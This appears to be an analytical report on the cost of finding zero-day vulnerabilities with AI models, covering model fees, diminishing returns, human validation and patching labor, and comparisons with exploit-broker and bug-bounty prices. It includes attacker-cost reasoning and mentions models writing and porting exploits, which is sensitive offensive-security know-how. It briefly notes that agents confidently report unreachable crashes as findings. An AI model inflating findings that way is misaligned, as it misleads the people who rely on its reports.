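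OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel fit this pattern. From July to October, the total bill more than doubled, while the price per exploit fell from $3,095 to $1,280, a factor of 2.4 in three months. This is better evidence of a trend than the cost of finding a single flaw, because both bills cover whole campaigns. If the price kept falling at this rate for a year, it would drop by a factor of 34, close to the fastest rate in the general study. However, OpenAI changed the model between the two runs and may have changed the scaffold and the targets.

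*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares the price of a token with the price of a task across the market, using 21,024 price records for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026. Its token price is a weighted average of three parts input and one part output. To estimate the price of a task, it multiplies a model's list price by the number of output tokens the model uses to complete a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, measured those token counts in July or August 2026. The study applies each model's count to all earlier months, so 66% of the per-task observations use a count measured after the month they describe. The method can show that one model uses fewer tokens than another, but it can't detect changes in a single model's token use over time.

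Someone budgeting a search for zero-days can't rely on either measure, because such a search uses far more input than output and most of the input is cached. The three-to-one blend for Claude Opus 4.6 is $10 per million tokens, but the invented run on that model cost 97 cents per million. The cost of a search can also follow a different trend from either measure. Anthropic charges twice as much for new input on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.6 ($10 against $5 per million) but half as much for cached input ($0.25 against $0.50). The input for the invented run would therefore cost only about 2% more on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 4.6 ($1.48 against $1.45).

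Prices also differ widely between models on the same day. The Israeli firm A Security ran seven models in the same four-agent system, on web applications with planted flaws that no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the cost per validated finding ranged from $0.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 39 times as much. Success rates explain little of the gap between DeepSeek and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3. DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM found 86%, but a validated finding cost 13 times as much with GLM.

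A Security's costs cover only the agents that exploit a suspected flaw, not the work of finding it. GLM's cost is based on official token rates, while the other models' costs are based on recorded spending. Still, the test comes closer to isolating the effect of the model than comparisons in which the scaffold also changed. A buyer who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to DeepSeek would have seen the price fall 39-fold immediately, without any technical progress. Some of the fall between two dates in a series like Xint's could also come from switching to a cheaper model.

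### Why the next flaw costs more

The prices above are for finding a given flaw. Finding new flaws gets harder over time because the easy ones tend to be found first. Researchers studied this problem in fuzzing before language models could do the work. Google had been fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 27,000 bugs. As developers fixed them, the same machines found fewer new ones. Böhme and Falk (2020) asked in *Fuzzing* how many more machines it would take to keep finding new bugs.

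The researchers ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. To simulate extra machines, they recorded how long each discovery took and divided that time by the number of machines. A flaw that took 80 minutes to find on one machine counted as taking ten minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share their progress instantly, so the real cost of adding machines would be higher.

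Böhme and Falk needed twice as many machines to find the same flaws in half the time. Each machine runs for half as long, so the total rent stays the same. But when they held the time fixed, each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. In their illustration, each new flaw found within 24 hours might need twice as many machines as the one before. A straight line relating flaws found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. The direct evidence on vulnerabilities comes from only 25 programs with one known flaw each, but Böhme and Falk found the same pattern for crashes and for the amount of code the fuzzer reached.

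For example, suppose a program has a series of flaws, each half as likely to be found in a given run as the one before. A $2 run has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the first, a 1 in 100 chance of finding the second, a 1 in 200 chance of finding the third, and so on. The expected costs of finding them are then $100, $200, $400 and so forth. Because any run can find any flaw, a searcher will have found roughly those flaws whose expected cost is no more than the total spent.

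| Total spending | Flaws found, roughly | Average cost | Added spending for the last flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $200 | 2 | $100 | $100 |
| $400 | 3 | $133 | $200 |
| $800 | 4 | $200 | $400 |
| $1,600 | 5 | $320 | $800 |
| $3,200 | 6 | $533 | $1,600 |

A searcher who stops after finding five flaws for $1,600 can truthfully report a cost of $320 per flaw, though the fifth alone took $800. If the maintainers fix those five and a second searcher spends another $1,600 with the same model, the second searcher finds about 0.9 of a flaw on average, at nearly $1,900 per flaw. If a new model makes each run ten times cheaper, the second searcher finds between three and four flaws for the same $1,600, at about $440 each, which is still more than the first searcher's $320.

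Finding one of the original flaws with the same new model would cost a tenth as much as before. Xint's test likewise shows how quickly the cost of finding one particular flaw can fall, but the cost of finding the next unknown flaw in V8 could have risen over the same months.

The example treats a model as a cheaper fuzzer. A more capable model can also make some flaws more likely to be found. It might detect an interaction between two distant pieces of code that its predecessor never would have, so that a flaw that was among the hardest to find becomes one of the easiest. How fast returns diminish in AI search therefore has to be measured.

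### Searching code that others have searched

In a small test by A Security, repeated runs of the same model gave diminishing returns. GLM 5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws per run and all of them across three runs. If its price of $10.49 per flaw is the average for a single run, each flaw found by the two extra runs cost about $130, 12 times the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash also found 86% per run but only 93% across three, so on the same assumption each extra flaw cost about $230, against an average of $9.54. Skipping leads that an earlier run had settled could reduce these costs somewhat. The percentages are also based on few flaws, since each test application contained only 14.

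Repeated searches can also waste money because, according to Xint, models working in a loop can keep returning to the same section of code or the same ideas. Xint says this while promoting its own architecture, but the file-by-file scaffold that Carlini and colleagues used for OpenBSD addresses the same problem.

Forescout's search of network software shows that a new method can find flaws in code people have already studied. Seven of its ten stacks had been part of Project Memoria, an earlier investigation that included about nine months of manual code analysis. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the AI system still found 66 zero-days across the ten stacks, though it rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws used for comparison. The $935 bill given earlier covered only the automated reading of code. Including tests that ran the software,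 the models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $18 to $35 per zero-day.

The rediscovery rate allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The system found 40% of the known flaws. If it found unknown ones at the same rate, its 66 zero-days came from a pool of about 164, and roughly 98 remain. The true number may be higher, because flaws that experts missed for years may be harder to find than known ones, and because Forescout wrote its scanning rules partly from records of earlier investigations, which would have helped the system find the known flaws. It may be lower if the model is good at finding flaws that people overlook. Either way, someone who paid for this sweep would have little reason to think the code was free of flaws.

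AI models have searched Firefox repeatedly. The GPT-6 Cyber search that Help Net Security reported found 81 high-severity flaws, nearly six times the 14 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found early in 2026, even though Mozilla had fixed hundreds of others in between. Böhme and Falk's result suggests that the later search would have found far fewer if the searcher and budget had stayed the same. But the model changed each time and the budgets are unknown, so OpenAI may have found the 81 cheaply with a much better model, or spent a great deal to find them.

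WordPress is a similar case. In November, after its maintainers had fixed the two flaws from Kues's session, Xint reported another way for an outsider to run code on a WordPress site without a password, while the site is updating its core software. Xint doesn't say how much this find cost. It also claims to have identified a blind spot in how models look for vulnerabilities. In its June answers to customers' questions, Xint credited Mythos with finding rare types of bug that earlier models had found only with extra prompting. That fits the idea that a new model makes it possible to find some hard flaws.

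The Linux kernel is the only one of these cases with costs for successive searches. Even if OpenAI's October run found all 166 of the July exploits again, the other 782 cost about $1,550 each, half the July price. Better models seem to have lowered the cost by more than the loss of easy flaws raised it, at least over three months. Part of the explanation may be that many of July's flaws, including the easy ones, were still unfixed in October. The evidence also comes largely from OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers and that independent verification was limited.

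A direct test would keep the model, the scaffold and the version of the code fixed, and count the distinct flaws found after 10, 100 and 1,000 runs. If each tenfold increase in runs added about the same number of flaws, AI search would follow the fuzzing result. Anthropic could draw this curve from its roughly 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, because the scaffold's records should show which flaws each run found. Xint's *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, which announced a September webinar, promised an analysis of the cost of each additional bug. A software company could use that figure, unlike an average, to decide when to stop searching.

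### How a price ages

The OpenBSD campaign shows why a price needs a date and a description of the code. If the general fall in price of 5 to 10 times a year applies to this kind of work, a search that cost $20,000 in April 2026 would have cost about $5,200 to $7,800 by November on the same code. The November range is closer to what an attacker would pay to find those flaws in an old, unpatched firewall. Someone planning to search the current version of OpenBSD can't count on that discount, because the 27-year-old flaw is gone and maintainers may have fixed many of the others. The next serious find could cost more than $20,000 even with a cheaper model.

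A cost figure should come with the model's name, because a date alone doesn't identify the model, and A Security's 39-fold range comes from models tested for the same report. It should also come with the reasoning setting and the prices the searcher paid for new input, cached input and output. Even with those details and the token counts, updating an old cost figure for a better model would require a new test, because nobody can calculate the new success rate from a price list.

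The search history is the hardest part to report, since a researcher may not know who else has searched the code. But the researcher can easily state the software version and any earlier searches they know about. Forescout could already usefully report separate costs and counts for the seven stacks it had studied before and the three it had not. If a zero-day cost $20 in the unstudied stacks and $60 in the others, a single average would be too high for owners of the unstudied stacks and too low for owners of the rest.

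## Human work and other costs missing from the bill

Nearly all the prices given so far are model fees. A search also needs people to check the model's findings, machines to run the search on, and someone to fix the flaws. Publishers seldom give a price for these. Where they report people's hours, their work appears to cost more than the model.

### A cost model in five parts

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a campaign into five parts:

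total = generation + validation + impact + remediation + triage

- Generation covers the model fees for all runs, plus tools such as build servers and storage.
- Validation means reproducing each candidate report, deciding whether it is real, and merging duplicates.
- Impact means showing what an attacker could do with the flaw, sometimes by writing an exploit.
- Remediation means preparing a patch, with tests and an explanation that maintainers can review.
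- Triage is the maintainers' own work of setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it.

Each of the last four parts equals the number of items times the hours per item times an hourly wage. The items are all the candidates in the validation part and only the confirmed flaws in the other three.

The hypothetical campaign from the first section, with 125 distinct candidates and 40 validated findings, shows how these parts add up. The hours below are invented, and the example assumes everyone earns $100 an hour.

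| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,000 runs × $2 | $2,000 |
| Validation | 125 candidates × 0.5 hours × $100 | $6,250 |
| Impact | 40 findings × 1 hour × $100 | $4,000 |
| Remediation | 40 findings × 4 hours × $100 | $16,000 |
| Triage | 40 findings × 2 hours × $100 | $8,000 |
| Total | | $36,250 |

For the price of a validated finding, Pesoli and colleagues use only the first two parts:

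cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)

The cost per finding here is ($2,000 + $6,250) ÷ (125 × 0.32), or $206, compared with $50 when only model fees are counted. The formula covers only the cost of knowing that a flaw exists. Adding impact, remediation and triage would bring the total to $906 per finding. The formula also leaves out the work of building the scaffold, which Pesoli and colleagues want publishers to report.

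Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the number of candidates gives (fee per candidate + checking cost per candidate) ÷ share of candidates confirmed. This has the same form as c/p, the expected cost of a first success, because a searcher pays to check false reports just as they pay for failed runs.

The model counts triage only for confirmed flaws, so a false report that reaches the maintainers adds nothing to that term. This makes sense if the searcher has already removed the false reports, but someone still had to assess the 90 Firefox reports that Mozilla didn't accept as vulnerabilities. The model counts that work as validation, even though Mozilla did part of it. A searcher who skips validation can therefore lower their own bill without reducing the total cost.

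### Adding the reviewers' hours

Forescout reported the fees and the roughly 80 hours of validation for its search of ten network stacks. It gave no wage, so the calculation below uses Pesoli and colleagues' assumption that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, including overheads.

| | At $100 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees for reading the code | $935 | $935 |
| 80 hours of validation | $8,000 | $20,000 |
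| Total | $8,935 | $20,935 |
| Per vulnerability (99) | $90 | $211 |
| Per zero-day (66) | $135 | $317 |

With the reviewers' time included, each zero-day costs about 10 to 22 times the earlier $14, and the fees make up only 4% to 10% of the total. Using Forescout's full model costs of $1,200 to $2,300, which include running the software, would change the cost per zero-day only slightly, to between $139 and $338.

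The hours are uncertain as well as the wage, because neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine specifies whether the 80 hours are one person's labor or elapsed time. If two people worked throughout, the labor cost would double. But the system was running tests during the last stage, with researchers stepping in to guide it, so some of the 80 hours may have been waiting time. It is still fairly safe to conclude that people cost more than the model. At $100 an hour, the $2.58 in fees for each raw finding would pay for 93 seconds of an expert's time, and Forescout spent an average of 13 minutes on each.

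Pesoli and colleagues make a similar calculation for the 112 Firefox reports, assuming half an hour to two hours for each:

112 × 0.5 hours × $100 = $5,600

112 × 2 hours × $250 = $56,000

That adds $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. They call this a sensitivity check, because Anthropic and Mozilla did not publish the hours spent. The tenfold range comes entirely from the assumptions. Even the low end is more than the $200 per vulnerability ($4,400 in total) that the search would have cost in model fees under one reading of Anthropic's comparison between finding and exploiting flaws.

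TrendAI's researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each WordPress plugin flaw, and Steven Yu told Help Net Security that human review was the main bottleneck. At that rate, verifying 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, after 72 hours of scanning. At the same assumed wages, verification adds $50 to $250 per flaw to the published cost of $20.

Including labor also makes some of the uncertainty about fees less important. Based on TrendAI's token count, the fee could be anywhere from under $1 to about $20 per flaw. Adding half an hour of labor at $100 an hour brings the total to between about $51 and $70. If Forescout's model fees fell tenfold, its cost per zero-day would fall only from $135 to $123. Cheaper models will save a campaign like this little money unless they also reduce the time people spend checking.

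### When a crash does the checking

Validation takes the least work for memory errors, because a crash detector can confirm them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company's early experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 read code without running it, produced too many false reports to be practical on a large scale. The scaffold Mozilla built in 2026 creates and runs test cases, so it can discard claims it cannot reproduce.

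Mozilla also avoids most of the work of showing a bug's impact. It generally rates severity from the type of memory error that the detector reports and assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. Mozilla may therefore urgently fix some bugs that no attacker could have used, but its engineers consider this a better use of their time than building exploits to check.

Even a real crash may not count as a finding. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes testing zlib, a widely used compression library, with an OpenAI security model. Early on, the model found a real crash that could happen only if another program used the library in an extremely unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable and set it aside. Trail of Bits warns that without strict rules about what counts as a finding, an agent will confidently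 report large numbers of such cases. Someone has to write those rules, and the firm doesn't report how many hours that work takes.

Logic flaws don't cause crashes, so finding them requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program should follow. Fuzzing with a model's help found none without the rule and one with it.

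Anthropic could score these tests automatically because it had a patched version of each program. An input counted as a success if the patched and unpatched versions responded to it differently. This method can't confirm a zero-day because no patch exists yet.

A model can do some of the checking instead. The same runs turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs, and Anthropic used a model to verify them and remove duplicates. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which is good evidence that at least about 60% were real. For the other 127, the main evidence in Help Net Security's account is the model's judgment. Using a model shifts the cost of validation from wages to tokens, but people still have to check a sample to learn how often the model is wrong.

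The security firm Finite State confirmed a much smaller share of its candidates when it searched device firmware, the software built into equipment such as routers. Its system produced 802 possible flaws of one type that survived initial triage, and the researchers proved 68 of them (8.5%) with reproducible tests. If each candidate took 30 to 60 minutes to check, as in the WordPress search, validation would cost about $590 to $2,950 per proven flaw at the assumed wages. That estimate includes the cost of checking the other 734 candidates, which were not necessarily false, since Finite State also had trouble simulating the devices.

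### Building the system and choosing the target

Forescout's figures cover only the use of a finished system. They leave out the time its researchers spent writing and refining 32 scanning rules, preparing environments for running the software and improving the agents' instructions. The firm's comparison with human work also leaves out this time. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's estimate that the 90-hour job would have taken nine months without AI.

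The more often someone reuses the system, the less its preparation adds to the price of each zero-day. Suppose Forescout's preparation took one person a month, or 160 hours. At the assumed wages, that would cost $16,000 to $40,000 and add $242 to $606 to each zero-day. Spread over ten similar campaigns, it would add only $24 to $61. A price that leaves out this work can be fair for Forescout's next search but far too low for a company starting from nothing.

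The amount of preparation varies widely. TrendAI and CHT Security built their system in three days. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a scaffold with more than 100 specialized agents. A dedicated team built the scaffold, which helped find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows. Mozilla saved some work by adding its scaffold to an existing fuzzing system, but it needed a process for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Mozilla found that other projects may be able to reuse the scaffold but not this process, which depends on each project's code and tools. Once the process was in place, switching to a new model was easy, so the setup cost could be spread over later searches.

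Models can also do some of the building. In the zlib test, GPT-5.5-Cyber took a day to set up a fuzzing campaign that Trail of Bits believes would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. If that means two to four weeks, the model replaced $8,000 to $40,000 of labor at the assumed wages. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on the project and does not report the token cost, so the net saving is unknown. But preparation costs may fall quickly for well-understood methods such as fuzzing.

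Running the tests also costs money. In the final of DARPA's competition, cloud computing accounted for 77% of the spending, more than three times as much as model fees. The teams did a lot of fuzzing, so the share would probably be lower in a search that relies mostly on reading code. Mozilla ran its search on many temporary virtual machines at once but did not report their cost.

Testing exploits on physical equipment also risks damaging it. Forescout used Claude to adapt a known exploit from one model of industrial controller to another. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* puts the API bill at more than $500 and says the work needed heavy input from researchers. The bill doesn't include the cost of replacing the test device, which the process eventually left unusable, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*.

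An expert's choice of target can save more than any of these items cost, and it is rarely recorded as working time. Mozilla uses human judgment and automated signals to choose which files and functions its system examines. Trail of Bits told its model which type of bug to look for in zlib. In Heelan's search of the Linux kernel, giving the model only the relevant command cut the cost of finding a known flaw by a factor of about 30. Someone without this knowledge would have to spend more on runs to get the same result, so an expert's bill underestimates what a beginner would spend. Kues's WordPress search is a partial exception, because his instructions would have suited almost any web application.

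### Work that maintainers do

According to Mozilla, asking a model to find a problem is cheap and easy, while responding to the report is slow and expensive. A maintainer may have to study unfamiliar code, check which versions have the flaw, test a patch for side effects and coordinate a release. Pesoli and colleagues point out that volunteers often do this work at night or on weekends. They don't charge for it, so it isn't included in anyone's bill.

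Even accurate reports create a lot of work. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla doesn't say how many hours this took. If each of the 271 bugs it credits to Mythos Preview in one release took one working day, the labor would cost $800 to $2,000 per bug at the wages assumed above, or about $217,000 to $542,000 in total.

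In *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough*, Leano (2026) claims that customers of the security firm Xint are "drowning in true positives". Xint sells help with this problem and so benefits from the claim, but Mozilla's experience supports it. A model that made no false reports would remove much of the work of validating reports, but maintainers would still have to fix every real flaw.

False reports take up the same people's time. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told ITPro (*Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*) that vendors have to sort through false reports as well as a growing number of real ones. Confirming a flaw and giving it a catalog number can already take about three months. Some open-source projects have closed their reward programs because of worthless AI-generated reports. Yu also describes large backlogs at the Zero Day Initiative, which handles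 reports from researchers, and at the US standards agency NIST.

The searcher can take over part of this work. Pesoli and colleagues argue that organizations that look for flaws should pay for validation and prepare a patch before they contact the maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program that takes this approach, in which security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Each selected project gets one engineer for a week, according to Trail of Bits, which supplies the engineers. At the assumed wages, that is $4,000 to $10,000 per project before model fees.

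The project's first week gives a rough price for this more complete service. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* describes a five-day sprint with 25 Trail of Bits engineers, or about 1,000 hours if they worked full days. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues after the first week. At $100 to $250 an hour, the labor would cost $100,000 to $250,000, or about $870 to $2,170 for each change or issue. This probably overstates the cost per flaw, because many findings were still in private disclosure. If there were 200 bugs, the cost would be $500 to $1,250 each, and some of those bugs might not be vulnerabilities.

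Ready-made patches seem to save maintainers time. Hyrax (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, merged all eight fixes within hours of receiving them. The paper also raises the concern that the engineers may check findings with the same family of models that produced them. If the reviewers and the model miss the same error, a bad patch could be accepted, and the maintainers would have to correct it later.

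### List price, outlay and the provider's cost

Even the model fees in a published bill may differ from what another searcher would pay. Kues had a subscription, for example, and Anthropic charges half price for batch processing. Promotional credits can reduce the fees to zero, although the provider still pays for the computing.

These subsidies can be large. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reports that OpenAI has subsidized 20 trillion tokens of use on its code scanner. At 98 cents per million tokens, the average on Hacktron's bill for its Chrome exploit, those tokens would be worth about $20 million. The true value depends on OpenAI's prices and how much of the input was cached. A user of the scanner could accurately report a very low cost per flaw, but someone without the subsidy couldn't match it.

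Some models have a list price, but most people can't buy access at that price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* lists Claude Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, for participants in Anthropic's program only. That is five times the price of Opus 4.6, so with the same caching discount, the invented run from the first section would cost $9.75 instead of $1.95. An outsider repeating a Mythos search would need a different model, with a different success rate, so the published price is of little use for estimating what they would spend.

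A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price either. Its direct costs are computers and electricity, which may total much less than it charges customers. But these exclude the cost of training the model and the revenue the computers could have earned by serving customers instead of searching for flaws. The list price could be above or below the laboratory's real cost, depending on its profit margin and which expenses are counted.

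Users can download open-weight models and run them themselves, which replaces API fees with the cost of hardware and maintenance, but this is not always practical at home. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the 27-year-old flaw to OpenBSD describes testing GLM 5.1, which ran on its provider's computers. Five runs averaged 27 million tokens each. At the provider's prices, each would cost about $10 if it had the same mix of tokens as the invented run. A smaller model he tried could not complete the work.

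A cheaper model can also raise the total cost if it produces more false reports. Forescout confirmed 27% of its raw findings, at a cost of $90 per vulnerability, counting reviewers' time at $100 an hour. If a free model produced reports that took just as long to check, each would still cost about $22 to review. The cost per vulnerability would then exceed $90 if the confirmed share fell by more than about three percentage points, to below 24%.

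### What an attacker can skip

Most of these omissions make a published price too low, but an attacker doesn't have to pay for all of them.

| Cost left out | Error for a defender | Error for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Too low | Too low, but the attacker can stop at the first useful flaw |
| Showing impact | Too low if the maintainer wants proof | Too low, because an attack needs a working exploit |
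| Fixes and maintainers' triage | Too low | None |
| Building the scaffold | Too low, less so with each reuse | The same |
| Test machines and devices | Too low | Too low |
| Expert choice of target | Too low for anyone with less knowledge | The same |
| List price in place of the actual outlay | Either direction | Either direction |

Based on Forescout's figures, an attacker who needs only one zero-day could save most of the campaign's cost by stopping early. Forescout spent about 1.2 hours on validation per zero-day. An attacker with the same system could pay $935 for the full scan, then check reports in random order until one turned out to be a zero-day. At the assumed wages, this would cost about $1,060 to $1,240 on average, compared with $8,935 to $20,935 for Forescout's whole campaign, though that one flaw would cost more than Forescout's average per flaw. An attacker who values their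 own time at less than $100 an hour would spend even less.

Yu goes further and argues that any motivated attacker with a credit card can already run a search like his. That is plausible for poorly secured WordPress plugins, where a single flaw may be enough, but one flaw is usually not enough for a browser. Mozilla explains that an attacker generally has to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of defense. An attacker avoids the cost of patches and triage but may spend more than that on building the exploit. In Forescout's controller test, the researchers started with a working exploit for a similar device and still had to contribute so much that TechRadar considers the method impractical for ordinary criminals. A government may still be able to afford it, since it can pay for experts and replace the devices they break.

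## Comparisons with exploit prices, bounties and human researchers

The claim that AI has made zero-days thousands of times cheaper usually rests on comparing a model bill with an exploit broker's price. This compares the cost of producing one product with the selling price of another. A broker buys exploits from researchers and resells them, usually to government agencies or their contractors. The headline of Searchlight Cyber's WordPress report pairs a $25 model bill with a broker's price of $500,000, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. Anthropic's two crude Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each, while a broker offers up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, or 1,500 times as much.

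### What a broker's price buys

Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, published the most widely quoted price list in 2024. The table combines prices reported by 9to5Mac and by Pesoli and colleagues.

| Target | Offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | Up to $3 million |

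According to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, Crowdfense's highest offer was $9 million for an attack that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim. Crowdfense does not seem to have published a newer list. A later article in ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news outlet, still gives Crowdfense's top offers as $7 million for iOS and $5 million for Android. But public lists can lag behind the market. SecurityWeek reports that the head of Operation Zero, a Russian competitor, said in 2023 that other brokers were probably offering more than their lists showed.

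These offers are for a chain of exploits that together take an attacker from, for example, a text message to full control of the phone. Crowdfense, in an announcement quoted by Security Affairs, asks for full chains or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities" and offers $10,000 to $9 million. The chain must also work reliably on the software versions that the buyer's targets use.

Ellis's essay on the exploit market, *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), distinguishes four products: the flaw, a proven way to exploit it, the complete exploit chain, and the access the chain provides. Access also requires maintenance, because any software update can break the chain. In Ellis's example, maintaining a $7 million chain costs $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year. Most published AI bills cover finding the flaw, and some include an exploit. None of those discussed so far covers a complete iPhone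 chain, so none is comparable with the $7 million.

### Offers and payments

Brokers may also pay far less than the prices they advertise. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices and separates confirmed sales from advertised offers. It cites academic work suggesting that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. AI agents compiled much of the collection, so its entries need checking against the cited court records, leaks and news reports.

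The criminal case of Peter Williams is a rare record of an actual sale. Williams ran Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the US defense contractor L3Harris, and stole eight of its tools to sell to Operation Zero. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* puts the contracts at $4 million. Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) reports that the buyer paid $1.3 million. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) gives an estimate of $35 million for his employer's losses.

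| Measure | Eight tools | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $1.3 million | $162,500 |
| Contract value | $4 million | $500,000 |
| Estimated loss to the employer | $35 million | $4.4 million |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest, and none of them is the cost of developing the tools. The compilation calculates that Operation Zero's advertised $20 million was 124 times the average payment of $162,500. That overstates the discount, because the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone, and the case doesn't establish that any of the eight tools was a complete attack.

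### Why price and production cost differ

Pesoli and colleagues list five influences on an exploit's price: its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes. Production cost limits how many exploits reach the market, but it does not set the price by itself.

An exploit's price can vary several times over with its usefulness alone, even when the cost of finding the flaw is the same. According to the compilation, when the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux zero-day in 2007, one US agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and paid $50,000 without that condition.

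Exclusivity matters because a flaw loses its value once the software's maker can fix it. Fortune (2016) reports that the broker Exodus Intelligence offered researchers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping their finds secret. A 2024 forum listing in the compilation gives a rough idea of the price of exclusivity. The seller asked about $30,000 for a firewall exploit, or about $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer.

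Scarcity helps explain why the broker Zerodium raised its top Android offer to $2.5 million in 2019, above the $2 million it offered for iOS. Its chief executive told Security Affairs that improved security had made Android exploit chains very hard and slow to develop. In this case, production cost affected the price by limiting how many people could supply the chains.

Sellers may also want compensation for legal risk. Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison, and the US later imposed sanctions on Operation Zero. A buyer who can get the same access with a stolen password has little reason to pay millions for an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers used stolen credentials in 22% of breaches and exploited vulnerabilities in 20%.

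A price does put a loose upper limit on cost. Researchers who regularly sold WordPress exploits for $500,000 must have expected to spend less than that on each, including time spent on failed searches. At the expert wages assumed earlier, $100 to $250 an hour, $500,000 pays for 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or roughly one to two and a half years full-time. Searchlight's comparison would measure the fall in cost only if a human expert needed that long for each find, and there is no evidence for this. The ratio also depends on which broker's price is used. In 2019 Zerodium offered $100,000 for this kind of WordPress exploit, which would cut the ratio from 20,000 to 4,000.

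### What bug bounties measure

A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays to an outsider who reports a flaw in its products. The researcher provides enough evidence for the company to act, but usually doesn't have to build an exploit chain that works in a real attack. Bounties are therefore a closer comparison than broker prices for what most AI searches produce. They still measure what a company will pay for a report rather than what the finder spent, and researchers whose searches fail receive nothing.

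Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $12 million. The totals alone don't show whether Google rewarded more reports, as one would expect if discovery had become cheaper, or paid more for each one, which would fit discovery becoming harder.

In 2026 Google changed its rewards and bonuses for Android and Chrome to favor the types of report and flaw it considers most valuable for security. Pesoli and colleagues interpret this as a response to AI. They expect companies to pay less for unconfirmed reports as these become cheap to produce, and more for reports that include reliable tests, an impact analysis or a patch.

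This is plausible, but the changes are weak evidence that finding real flaws has become cheaper, because a company receiving more false reports would also want to reward better evidence. The closures of open-source bounty programs that ITPro reports show that bad reports are easy to write, but they are little help in estimating what it costs to produce a good one.

Apple's 2025 announcement, quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, doubled the maximum reward for attacks over a nearby wireless connection to $1 million. Ellis adds that Apple raised the payout for full chains to $2 million. These increases are consistent with the theory of Pesoli and colleagues, who expect chains to remain scarce while simpler findings become common. But their theory is also consistent with lower rewards, so it needs other evidence to support it.

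The number of flaws disclosed is more direct evidence about supply. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly additions to the public catalog of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. Each flaw may have become cheaper to find, but the increase could also have come from companies spending twice as much on searching.

### Nine months against 90 hours

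A fairer comparison is between an AI-assisted search and people doing the same job without AI, but few measured examples exist. Heelan found one Linux flaw by hand before testing whether a model could find it, but the manual search has no published cost. Trail of Bits estimated that its zlib setup, which took one day with AI, would have taken a person weeks. It did not have anyone do the work by hand to check.

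Forescout's comparison of nine months with 90 hours is the most detailed. Geller calls the nine months an estimate, but Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) traces the figure to the manual code analysis in Project Memoria, so it reflects real work on a different task.

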